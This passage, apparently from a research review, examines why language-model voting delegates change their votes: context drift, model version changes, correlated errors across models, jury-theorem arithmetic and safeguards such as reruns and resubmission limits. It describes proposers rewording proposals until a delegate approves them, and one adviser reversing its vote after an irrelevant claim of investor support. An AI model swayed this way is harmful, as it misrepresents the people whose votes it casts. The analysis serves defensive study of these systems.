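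High consistency could mean that the arguments were not new to the models or that the models gave them little weight. To tell which, a tester would have to add a fact that should reverse the vote, such as the winning contractor's bankruptcy.

Irrelevant reading can also change a model's views. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), models read long political texts and then stated their positions again. After Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, 21.5% of GPT-5's positions and 47.1% of Grok 4's had shifted. After Machiavelli's *The Prince*, the figures were 11.8% and 15.7%. A voting agent that keeps everything it reads in one long conversation may therefore vote differently on the same proposal later, even without new information about it.

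### When a model can see its earlier vote

An agent may keep a record of its votes to stay consistent. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how such a record affects later answers in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. Their models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then answered again with advice from a fictional second model. When the models answered again, the researchers either showed them their first answer or hid it.

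Gemma changed 32.5% of its answers when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. When Gemma received advice that contradicted its first answer, the rates were 85% and 39%. It never changed its answer when the first one was shown and no advice was given.

Two further experiments help explain this. When the researchers replaced Gemma's answer to a trivial question with a wrong one, it usually corrected the mistake, so it wasn't simply copying. But when they told it that the visible answer came from another model, it no longer stuck to that answer.

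The same models also gave too much weight to contrary advice. When Gemma could not see its earlier answer, such advice lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. Supporting advice raised its confidence by about the right amount. Showing the model a record of its past votes partly offsets this weakness, but it also makes the model resist good advice.

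Huang and Zhang found that newer models also tend to stick to their earlier answers. They chose verdicts that a model rarely gave, which fresh answers contradicted 79% of the time. When the conversation showed the rare verdict as the model's own, the model contradicted it only about 42% of the time, or about 31% if the verdict came with reasons. An unusual vote can therefore become the model's settled position just because the agent saved it. Reasons did little to protect a model's usual answer against objections, and reduced the effect of a stated opinion by only three points on average.

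Saved reasoning can also make a model less likely to correct an error. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a complete calculation with one mistake, presented as its own work. It corrected the answer in 57% of replies after "I don't think your answer is right" and in 38% after "Are you sure?". The full calculation reduced the effect of these objections by 29 and 41 percentage points, respectively, compared with a record that showed only the wrong result.

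A model's earlier answer can affect a later one even when the two questions are on different subjects. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed either "Yes" or "No" in a conversation as the model's reply to one question and measured its answer to another. The inserted word shifted the second answer, and how it did so depended on the model's size and training. When an agent votes on a long ballot in one conversation, its vote on a playground may therefore affect its vote on a bus shelter.

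The safest procedure is to take the new vote in a fresh conversation that doesn't include the old vote, then compare the two. If they differ, the agent can read its earlier reasons and explain what has changed.

### When a new version takes over

Replacing a model can change far more votes than asking the same model again. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave 20 models the same instructions and the official review form, and had them review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A rating of 3 or 4 out of 4 counts as a vote to accept.

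On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 voted to accept 62% and Opus 5.5 only 10%. The newer version reversed 95 acceptances and no rejections, so 52% of the verdicts changed. On 60 papers, the acceptance rate fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, again with no rejections reversed. When Guo ran each of these four models a second time on up to 24 papers, between one and five verdicts changed per model.

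The smaller set also shows what happened between the two Opus versions:

| Version of Claude Opus | Papers rated for acceptance |
|---|---|
| 4.6 | 82% |
| 4.7 | 46% |
| 4.8 | 54% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 5.5 | 12% |

The models' acceptance rates still differed widely when Guo gave them clearer instructions. Told to accept roughly the top 30% of papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the smaller set and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

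The newer version is not necessarily a worse judge. Guo removed the scores from both versions' reviews and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate the papers from the criticisms alone. GPT-6.1 Sol put over a third of the papers on the accept side when it read Opus 4.6's criticisms, but only 1% when it read Opus 5.5's. In a neutral rewrite, Opus 5.5's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6, and a check against the papers supported more than 80% of them in both cases. Opus 5.5 therefore seems to find more real faults, but it then rejects almost everything. About 24% of all first-round human ratings at the conference were on the accept side, so Opus 4.6 was much more lenient than people and Opus 5.5 was stricter.

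The two versions agreed more on how the papers ranked than on which to accept. Their rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. If each version accepted its own top 30%, they would agree on about 83% of papers, compared with 57% using their ratings. A city that ranks projects for a fixed budget could use this method after replacing a model. It wouldn't help with a single yes-or-no proposal, because there is nothing to rank it against.

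Some replacements have a smaller effect. In Guo's study, six of 11 steps from one generation to the next lowered the acceptance rate by 25 to 71 points, and the other five changed it by no more than 12. The political direction of the change also varies. Barmettler compared 12 older models with their successors on a Swiss policy questionnaire and found that six moved one way and six the other, although a sample this small could miss a modest trend.

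A new version of a model may also adapt to users differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same scripted conversations with Grok 3 in February and Grok 4.3 in July. The newer model still adapted its answers to conservative users but no longer to liberal ones. A similar change in a personal voting agent could shift one group's votes but not another's. The comparison was possible only because the researcher had saved the February conversations.

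### Changes under the same name

Providers can also change a system without announcing a new version. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot set-ups the same questions twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. The chatbots scored 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5.

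Most judgments were steady. When a model scored the same action twice in one day, the two scores had opposite signs in under 1% of cases for the Claude models and almost 4% for Gemini. Scores drifted slowly over the month. For the Claude models and Gemini, waiting 25 days usually changed the scores less than switching to another company's chatbot did.

There were three exceptions. Mistral's scores moved towards zero and its confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale after a redesign that users saw mainly as a renamed option. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 rated the reforms lower and also reported a different knowledge cut-off date. Claude Opus 5 was much more neutral on five days in the week before Opus 5.5 came out, scoring 8% to 14% of actions as zero, depending on the setting, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. On a ballot, those zeros would look like abstentions, and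 the interface would not have explained them.

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) also found sudden, lasting shifts in answers, some without a known cause. Software developers can often request a fixed version of a model, but its answers can still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a fixed version's moral judgments changed between June and August, and that it began refusing two questions it had previously answered. By contrast, when Huang and Zhang sent the same prompts a month later, only two of 41 comparisons showed a reliable difference, about as many as chance would produce.

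No published study appears to follow a model's votes on one governance proposal over several months. Vasilyev's is the closest, but it lasted only 30 days, the presidential actions had already happened, and the scale for reforms had no negative values, so a chatbot could not switch to opposing one. An organisation could collect this data itself by saving the exact text of a few past proposals and running each one 20 times every month, always in a new conversation. If the share of yes votes on an unchanged proposal fell from 80% to 30%, the organisation would know that the system had changed before relying on it for the next real vote.

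## How unstable votes add up when models hold voting power

The effect of a flip depends on how the system counts votes. In Gemini's advice to German voters, flips in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Random flips do the same over hundreds of participatory budgeting ballots, where the method of equal shares also limits how much money each ballot controls. But a safety judge gives one verdict per case, so no other vote can offset its flip, and an asset manager's flip applies to every share the manager votes. Cybergov's two-of-three rule keeps some flips from changing the result, while discussion in a committee can amplify them.

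### Five tries for a weak proposal

Suppose a DAO has a model as a delegate, and this delegate approves a certain weak proposal on 15% of presentations. If the proposer submits it five times and the tries are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.15)^5 = 1 − 0.85^5 ≈ 56%

Although the delegate is right 85% of the time, the proposal will probably pass because it can be resubmitted after each rejection. Once a treasury has paid out, it can rarely get the money back.

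Now suppose the DAO has three independent delegates, each with the same 15% error rate, and requires two approvals. The weak proposal passes with probability 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³, or about 6%. If it is submitted five times, the chance that it passes at least once is about 27%.

If the three delegates always make mistakes together, the figures return to 15% and 56%. This could happen if one program summarises each proposal for all three, as Cybergov's cleaning model does, and the summary leaves out a fatal flaw on 15% of runs.

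All the five-try figures assume that tries are independent and that every weak proposal has the same chance of approval. But a 15% error rate could also mean that the delegate always approves the same 15% of weak proposals and rejects the rest, in which case resubmitting them unchanged would make no difference. Between these extremes, a delegate might approve half of all weak proposals 30% of the time and never approve the other half. In that case, 42% would pass within five tries. If runs are independent and the average error rate is 15%, at most 56% of weak proposals can pass within five unchanged submissions.

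A proposer who learns from each refusal can do better. If each revision raises the chance of approval by five percentage points, from 15% on the first try to 35% on the fifth, the chance of passing at least once in five tries is 77%. Some revisions improve the proposal, for example by adding a missing budget, so approving it may be the right decision. Others only change the wording to something the delegate likes.

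### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for using several delegates goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 applies to a choice between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, that p is above 50%, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority decision, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. For an odd number of voters M, it is

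P(majority right) = sum, for k from (M + 1)/2 to M, of C(M, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(M − k)

Here C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of M, so each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right. When p is 85%, the majority is right 94% of the time with three voters and 99.4% with nine. Nine independent delegates would approve the weak proposal 0.6% of the time, and the chance that they would approve it at least once in five tries is about 3%.

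When each delegate is less than 50% likely to vote correctly, Condorcet's jury theorem implies that adding delegates makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If a proposer words a bad proposal so that each delegate independently approves it 60% of the time, a majority of three delegates approves it 65% of the time, and a majority of nine approves it 73% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that the question being voted on has a correct answer. A vote on a proposal with a false budget clearly has one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that critics question whether political and moral decisions do.

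Language models fit the independence condition least well. Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because they may share evidence, concepts, methods or working conditions. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is true of every courtroom and many expert panels. For example, if all the jurors see the same forged letter, adding more jurors won't expose it.

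The encyclopedia describes a more realistic version of the theorem, in which circumstances limit how reliable even a very large group can be. Suppose 10% of weak proposals are misleading enough that each delegate will probably approve them, while each delegate will probably reject the rest. With enough delegates, about 10% of weak proposals will pass, and adding more delegates won't lower this figure.

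Models have many such common causes. Different companies train their models on much of the same public text, and models from one company may also share training methods. An organisation may give all of them the same prompt and documents.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for which company had made each model.

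People are also drawn to the same wrong answers, but perhaps less often than models are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

The formula for effective voters in a three-member debate also works for larger panels. With n voters and an average correlation ρ between their errors,

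effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of n models have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, which approaches 1/ρ as n grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that above about 2.6.

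The models' majority answer was right on 72% of these questions, about the same as the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached 94%. Even when all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. An error means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and many of the questions were ambiguous, so some of the answers counted as wrong may have been defensible. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

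Newer models also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from a general test, the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes their three votes worth 1.4 independent ones. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93% of the time. The majority of three equally accurate, independent judges would have been right about 98% of the time. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority was right 68% of the time, worse than the models' average of 71%.

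Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied decisions closer to votes on proposals. They had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, maths solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. For open models from different families, the correlation between their underlying tendencies to err was about 0.6. Across repeated runs of the same model at a temperature of 0.7, the median correlation was 1.00. This suggests that a model's errors mostly recur on the same cases, so resubmitting an unchanged proposal would usually add much less than the example implies.

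Their model of shared errors can be applied to the weak proposal. A correlation of 0.6 between underlying tendencies corresponds to about 0.35 between the delegates' actual verdicts, close to Kohli's 0.39. As the number of delegates grows, the chance of a wrong majority falls towards

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, p is each delegate's accuracy and ρ is the underlying correlation.

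| Who decides | Weak proposal passes on one try | Passes within five independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| One delegate | 15% | 56% |
| Three delegates, independent errors | 6% | 27% |
| Three delegates, correlation of 0.6 | 12% | 47% |
| Unlimited delegates, correlation of 0.6 | 9% | 38% |
| Three delegates that always err together | 15% | 56% |

At this correlation, adding two delegates gives only about a third of the reduction it would give if the delegates were independent. The five-try figures for correlated delegates are upper limits for unchanged text, because the measured correlations come from models failing on the same cases.

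A correlation between models' errors on one task may not hold on another. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair in Kohli's test, with a correlation of 0.60. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 other tasks, their correlation was 0.12, while eight other models averaged 0.90. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions, but the size of the effect depended on who graded the answers. A DAO would therefore need to measure shared errors on its own past proposals.

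### When flips cancel and when they decide

Suppose 1,000 members each have a personal voting agent with a 55% chance of voting yes on a motion. If the agents' runs are independent, the number of yes votes will usually be within about 30 of 550, and the motion will fail less than 0.1% of the time. But if a provider runs the model once and casts the same vote for everyone, the motion will fail 45% of the time, even though each agent's flip rate is the same.

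Independent runs don't protect against flips caused by wording. If an opponent rewrites the motion so that each agent's chance of voting yes falls from 55% to 45%, the expected number of yes votes drops from 550 to 450 and the motion almost always fails. The random differences between agents still cancel out, which makes the manipulated result more certain.

A wide margin protects the result from a single flip. If 1,000 other voters each vote by tossing a fair coin, they tie about 2.5% of the time, and one more vote then decides the result. If each has a 60% chance of voting yes, the chance of a tie is less than one in a billion. Models may also flip most often on close votes.

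A delegate with enough voting power can overturn even a moderately wide margin by changing its vote. Switching from aye to nay changes the margin by twice the delegate's voting power, so a switch by Cybergov would change it by 400,000 DOT. Each of the seven full delegates on Polkadot could change it by 4 million DOT. If all seven had relied on the same model, a switch in that model's vote could have changed the margin by 28 million DOT.

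Low turnout increases a delegate's influence. Capponi and colleagues note that often well under 10% of a DAO's eligible members vote and that a few large holders dominate the results. If holders of only 10% of all tokens vote, a delegate with 1% of all tokens casts a tenth of the votes.

Errors in one direction can also decide a close election. If a model voting in place of people understated a candidate's share by 3.1 points, the size of Claude's overall error in 2020, a candidate with 52% support would lose. Qi and colleagues found that running each prediction five times and taking the majority did not measurably reduce the largest error among racial and ethnic groups. In 2020, that error was an overestimate of more than 13 points in the Democratic share among Native American voters, although the survey included only 89 of them.

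Some decisions build on earlier ones. If a project needs four approvals in a row and each vote has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 19%. An early mistake may also change what later votes are about. If a model wrongly approves a bridge and the town pays for half of it, the next vote is on whether to finish the bridge rather than whether to start it.

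When a DAO splits one decision into several votes, a single changed vote can reverse the outcome. Suppose a grant must be affordable, useful and deliverable, and each of three delegates judges that it fails a different condition. If they vote on each condition separately, all three pass by two votes to one and the DAO awards the grant, even though every delegate would have rejected it in a single overall vote. If one delegate switches its vote on a condition it had accepted, the grant fails.

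### Which errors each safeguard removes

The table applies several voting rules to the weak proposals. In the middle column, each model has an independent 15% chance of approving a weak proposal on each run. In the last column, every model approves the same 15% of weak proposals every time.

| Voting rule | Pass if errors are random | Pass if all models share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One run, up to five submissions | 56% | 15% |
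| One run, up to two submissions | 28% | 15% |
| Majority of five runs, one submission | 3% | 15% |
| Majority of five runs, up to five submissions | 13% | 15% |
| Two of three models, one submission | 6% | 15% |
| All of three models, one submission | 0.3% | 15% |

Repeated runs remove random flips if the organisation decides the number of runs in advance and counts them all. With five runs, a weak proposal passes 56% of the time if one approval is enough, but only 3% of the time if a majority is required. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that as the number of runs grows, the majority vote settles on the model's usual answer, right or wrong. In Li and Hai's tests, reruns mostly repeated the same errors, and taking the majority of three runs brought almost no improvement.

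**Randomised order** removes the advantage of a place in the list but has no effect on a preference for certain kinds of project.

Using **several wordings** makes it harder to win with one carefully tuned text, and may also reduce ordinary errors. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), one model classified speakers at city council meetings from three different presentations of the material. Between 24% and 30% of the errors from each presentation were unique to it, and the majority vote was 87.7% accurate, better than any of the three alone. But when Hossain and colleagues tried two styles of instructions, judges with different styles shared as many errors on the main test as judges with the same style. Rewording also can't help if every version contains the same false claim about the budget.

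**Abstention when versions or models disagree** sends unstable cases to people. If three independent delegates are each right 85% of the time, they disagree on 38% of proposals, so the organisation needs enough reviewers. Delegates can disagree this often without any of them being faulty. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent on 61% of questions, although the majority is almost always right. A narrow split is still a reason for caution, because with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

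Delegates that all miss the same problem won't disagree about it, so this safeguard doesn't catch it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that a panel also decline to decide when its leading answer fails an independent check. For a grant proposal, the check could be adding up the budget or contacting a supposed partner.

A stricter rule such as unanimity also rejects more good proposals. If each of three delegates independently approves good proposals 85% of the time, 94% of good proposals pass when two approvals are enough, but only 61% pass when all three are necessary. The right threshold depends on whether it is more harmful to approve a bad proposal or reject a good one. Li and Hai found that choosing the threshold this way reduced losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Taking correlated errors into account as well reduced them by about another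 3% of the original loss.

Limits on resubmission reduce the advantage of trying again after an unlucky refusal. If errors are random, allowing one resubmission instead of four cuts the chance of passing from 56% to 28%. The limit should also cover lightly edited versions, or a proposer could get around it by changing the title. Tries that a proposer makes on a private copy of the delegate can't be counted.

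Trying several delegates may also help a proposer less than it seems, because their models can share errors. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the choices had been independent. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that such failures can affect the same people or groups everywhere. Shared errors can therefore keep a proposer from finding a lenient delegate for a weak proposal, but they can also lead every delegate to reject a good one.

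Combining diverse models removes errors that the models don't share, but different brand names are poor evidence that models make different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using an auditor from another model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the original judge. The biggest gains came from pairing a model that was reluctant to decide with a decisive one.

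Adding weaker models to a panel can make its votes more independent, but it can also add errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8 on the general test, and accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%. The three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did better on their own, at 93%. On the safety dataset, however, the mixed panel was the most accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a clearer failure of majority voting. The majority of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98% of questions, but the votes didn't show which model was right.

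None of these safeguards removes a bias that every model, wording and run shares. Removing whatever triggers the bias sometimes reduces it. When Qi and colleagues left gender out of the voter descriptions, Claude's largest error for either gender fell by 42%, with no significant loss of accuracy. But leaving out race increased the errors for racial groups. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community also roughly doubled Claude's worst error for such a group in 2020.

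To find a shared bias, an organisation needs answers that don't come from the models. It could have the delegates vote on past proposals whose results are known, or on invented ones with deliberate flaws, and count how many flawed proposals all of them approve. It should also have people check a random sample of unanimous approvals, since a rule that refers only disagreements would never send these for review. If 15 of 100 unanimous approvals were mistakes, checking 20 at random would find three on average, and would find none less than 3% of the time.

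## Noise, misalignment or a legitimate change of mind

The right response to a changed vote depends on why it changed. Averaging over repeated runs removes some changes but not others, and an organisation should welcome some changes.

If a flip is noise, the model has a steady leaning, and chance decides which answer appears on each run. Such flips favour nobody over many cases, and taking the majority answer over enough runs removes them unless the options are almost tied. The party advice that Atkinson and Saproza collected fits this reading well, because the switches between rounds largely cancelled out. Some apparent changes of mind are only a return to the model's usual answer. When Huang and Zhang started a conversation from a verdict the model rarely gave, an objection raised the rate of return to the usual verdict by 33 to 77 percentage points in nine of ten models, almost regardless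 of how the objection was worded.

A flip is a sign of misalignment, even if the model has no hidden goal, when the vote depends on something that the people the model represents would reject as a reason, such as a project's place in the list. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, the adviser reversed its recommendation on a Disney proposal after an edit that included a claim of investor support, although nothing in its instructions made popularity a reason to vote yes. If the claim caused the reversal, the edit exposed a susceptibility the adviser already had.

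A change of mind is legitimate if it follows relevant new content. The clearest cases come from questions with known answers. In one of the committee experiments, Llama 3.1-8B corrected many of its maths answers after reading a stronger model's reasoning. A flip rate of zero would have ruled out these corrections.

More than one explanation can apply to the same model. A model can be undecided enough for chance to change its vote and still favour whichever option comes first.

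### Why predictable drift is not updating

A delegate that learns from evidence can't predict which way new evidence will move its belief on average, because it should already have adjusted its belief for any shift it could predict.

Take a delegate that sees a 60% chance that a planned cycle path will be well used. The town is about to publish a traffic survey. If the path is going to be well used, the survey will show high demand with probability 80%. If not, it will still do so with probability 30%. The overall chance of a high result is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the delegate's belief after each result:

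| Survey result | Chance of this result | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| High demand | 60% | 0.48 / 0.60 = 80% |
| Low demand | 40% | 0.12 / 0.40 = 30% |

The average later belief, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, which is where the delegate started. The same holds for any numbers:

expected later belief = present belief

Suppose every applicant who is refused writes back to object, without adding any facts, and the delegate's belief in the project rises by 15 points each time. Applicants were certain to object whether their projects were good or bad, so the objection carried no information about the project, and the predictable rise in belief is not learning.

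Votes don't follow this rule exactly, because a vote only records which side of a threshold the belief is on. If the delegate votes yes whenever its belief is above 50%, it votes yes before the survey and has a 40% chance of switching to no afterwards. It can only switch in one direction, even though it has updated perfectly. A tester should therefore compare the model's stated probabilities before and after, or at least include both proposals it initially opposes and proposals it initially supports.

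Drift across many proposals shows that something is wrong, but the updating may be sound. A model that starts out too pessimistic about every grant will rightly become more optimistic on average as good evidence arrives. The rule also covers only beliefs about a fixed question. Whether the town can afford the path this month is a new question every month, so as the budget shrinks, a delegate can correctly change one vote after another to no.

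### Tests that separate the readings

The first step, as described for the Disney proposal, is to run the old and new texts several times each. If the model votes yes in two of 20 runs on the old text and four of 20 on the new one, chance alone can explain the difference.

If the text did cause the change, the tester can then find out which part. A revised proposal might have a fuller budget, a list of supporters and a new title. The tester can undo each revision separately and see which reversal changes the vote back. The people the model represents should decide whether that part is a good reason to change a vote. They should decide before they learn which way the vote moved, since people tend to judge reasons more favorably when they like the result.

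It also helps to reverse the new information. If news that a project will cost 20% less makes a yes more likely, news that it will cost 20% more should make a yes less likely. A model that becomes more likely to vote yes in both cases is reacting to something other than the cost.

The table applies these tests to one flip from each of three cases. In the third, DAO-AI changed its vote after seeing the forum discussion and the running count.

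| Test | A German voter's recommended party | The Disney proposal | A changed DAO-AI vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the vote change on identical text? | Yes | No published repeats | No published repeats |
| Do changes favour one side across many cases? | Barely | Only one case | Somewhat: about 80 towards the eventual winner, 54 away |
| Is the new content a good reason? | There was none | No, under the adviser's instructions | The discussion may be, the count is doubtful |
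| Likely reading | Noise | Misalignment, if repeats confirm the flip | Undecided |

The voter's case is the easiest, because nothing in the question changed. But noise explains only the switches, not Gemini's tilt towards the AfD.

A useful test for DAO-AI would be to repeat the later vote without showing the model the running count. If the model still casts its new vote, the discussion or other new information probably explains the change. If it returns to its earlier vote, it was following the other voters.

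### Whether models have stable values

Treating the flips as noise assumes that the model has a stable underlying preference, and researchers disagree about whether it does. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that large models have coherent values. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from getting a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a score that should be higher for outcomes the model prefers. The scores fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest, under 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes stayed similar across seven languages, when the wording or labels changed, and after long passages of unrelated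 software text.

Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair of options in both orders and averaged the answers, because even leading models sometimes chose the same letter both times. GPT-4o picked option A in either order when offered $3,000 or a car. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. The researchers conclude that a model forced to choose may express indifference by always picking the same letter. Counting these answers as an even split made the scores predict other choices better.

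*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) offers some independent support for this. It had two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model choose the better of two arguments, with each pair shown in both orders. When the order was reversed, the larger model changed its choice on 16.6% of the pairs that people had rated about equally, but on only 2.6% of those where people had a strong preference. The smaller model changed its choice on 22.7% of the clear pairs, so order effects in a weak model may simply mean that it can't identify the better argument.

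Even if an order effect reflects indifference, it still matters in a vote. If the ballot always lists two projects in the same order, a model with no preference between them will give all its votes to the same one.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that much of what looks like a model's values comes from the way researchers ask. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. In a simulated hiring task, asking a model to explain itself before rating cover letters also changed which cultural traits it favoured.

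Khan and colleagues then retested a prominent result from *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on the country. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of the 11 countries.

This is a serious objection to the original claim, but it doesn't show that the forced choices were meaningless. A model that has learned to treat all lives as equal may choose a neutral answer when one is offered and still lean one way when it isn't. In a voting system, the permitted answers can therefore determine whether a weak leaning becomes a vote. Cybergov's models could abstain, while Gemini had to name a party for every voter.

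### Later replies

Two papers from 2026 support *Utility Engineering* on coherence. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose, so that the choice had a consequence. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. Several models also strongly favoured one position in the list, and the researchers estimated this bias and removed it before scoring the tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven newer models' choices predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, but the paper also reports what its subtitle calls "A Utility-Behavior Gap". Wang and colleagues also cite an attempt to use models' preferences to make them work harder, which had no reliable effect. A model can therefore have a consistent ranking that has little effect on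 its behaviour.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 model set-ups, the average pass rate was 59.5%, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models could usually identify the better version, since they picked it about 97% of the time when shown two versions together.

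Size didn't explain the results. The mid-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 sizes and raised the smallest model's score from 25% to 58%.

The pass rate is an imperfect measure of coherence. One different answer in 20 can be enough to fail, so some failures may be small dips in a mostly sensible pattern. A model can also pass by ignoring the improvements, because its choices then never get worse. Claude Opus 4.6's choices changed little between the worst and best versions, which may explain part of its high score.

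Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures aren't noise because they cluster by topic, whereas noise would be spread evenly. With reasoning on, the average pass rate was 89% for statements about life and species but only 39% for those about personal freedom. But noise can cluster too, because chance has more influence where a model is nearly undecided, as in the earlier judging experiments.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) provides a better argument against pure noise. If a model has one ranking plus random error, and it prefers A to B and B to C more often than not, it should prefer A to C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models, and nearly all the results broke this pattern by more than chance allows. In a dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B tended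 to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Such violations remained when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

They suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and that each answer comes from one of them. On the car dilemmas, they estimate the equivalent of 4.9 equally weighted rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B and one for Gemma 4 31B. If they are right, a majority vote over many runs is in effect a vote among the model's rankings, and the result leaves out a minority viewpoint that some users share.

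It is less clear that these rankings are value systems. Explaining DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about which isotopes have longer half-lives also took the equivalent of 4.1 rankings, even though that question has a correct answer. Several rough methods of guessing could produce the same pattern.

These studies conflict less if they measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times in each order and averaged the answers, which shows where a model leans over many votes. Khan and colleagues show how much an answer can depend on the format used. A delegate usually votes once, in one format, so its individual votes can be unreliable even when its average leaning is stable.

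### When variance counts as misalignment

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by being erratic. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right vote is yes, with a yes counted as 1 and a no as 0. If the model votes yes with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p).

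| Chance of the right vote | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance | Chance that two runs disagree |
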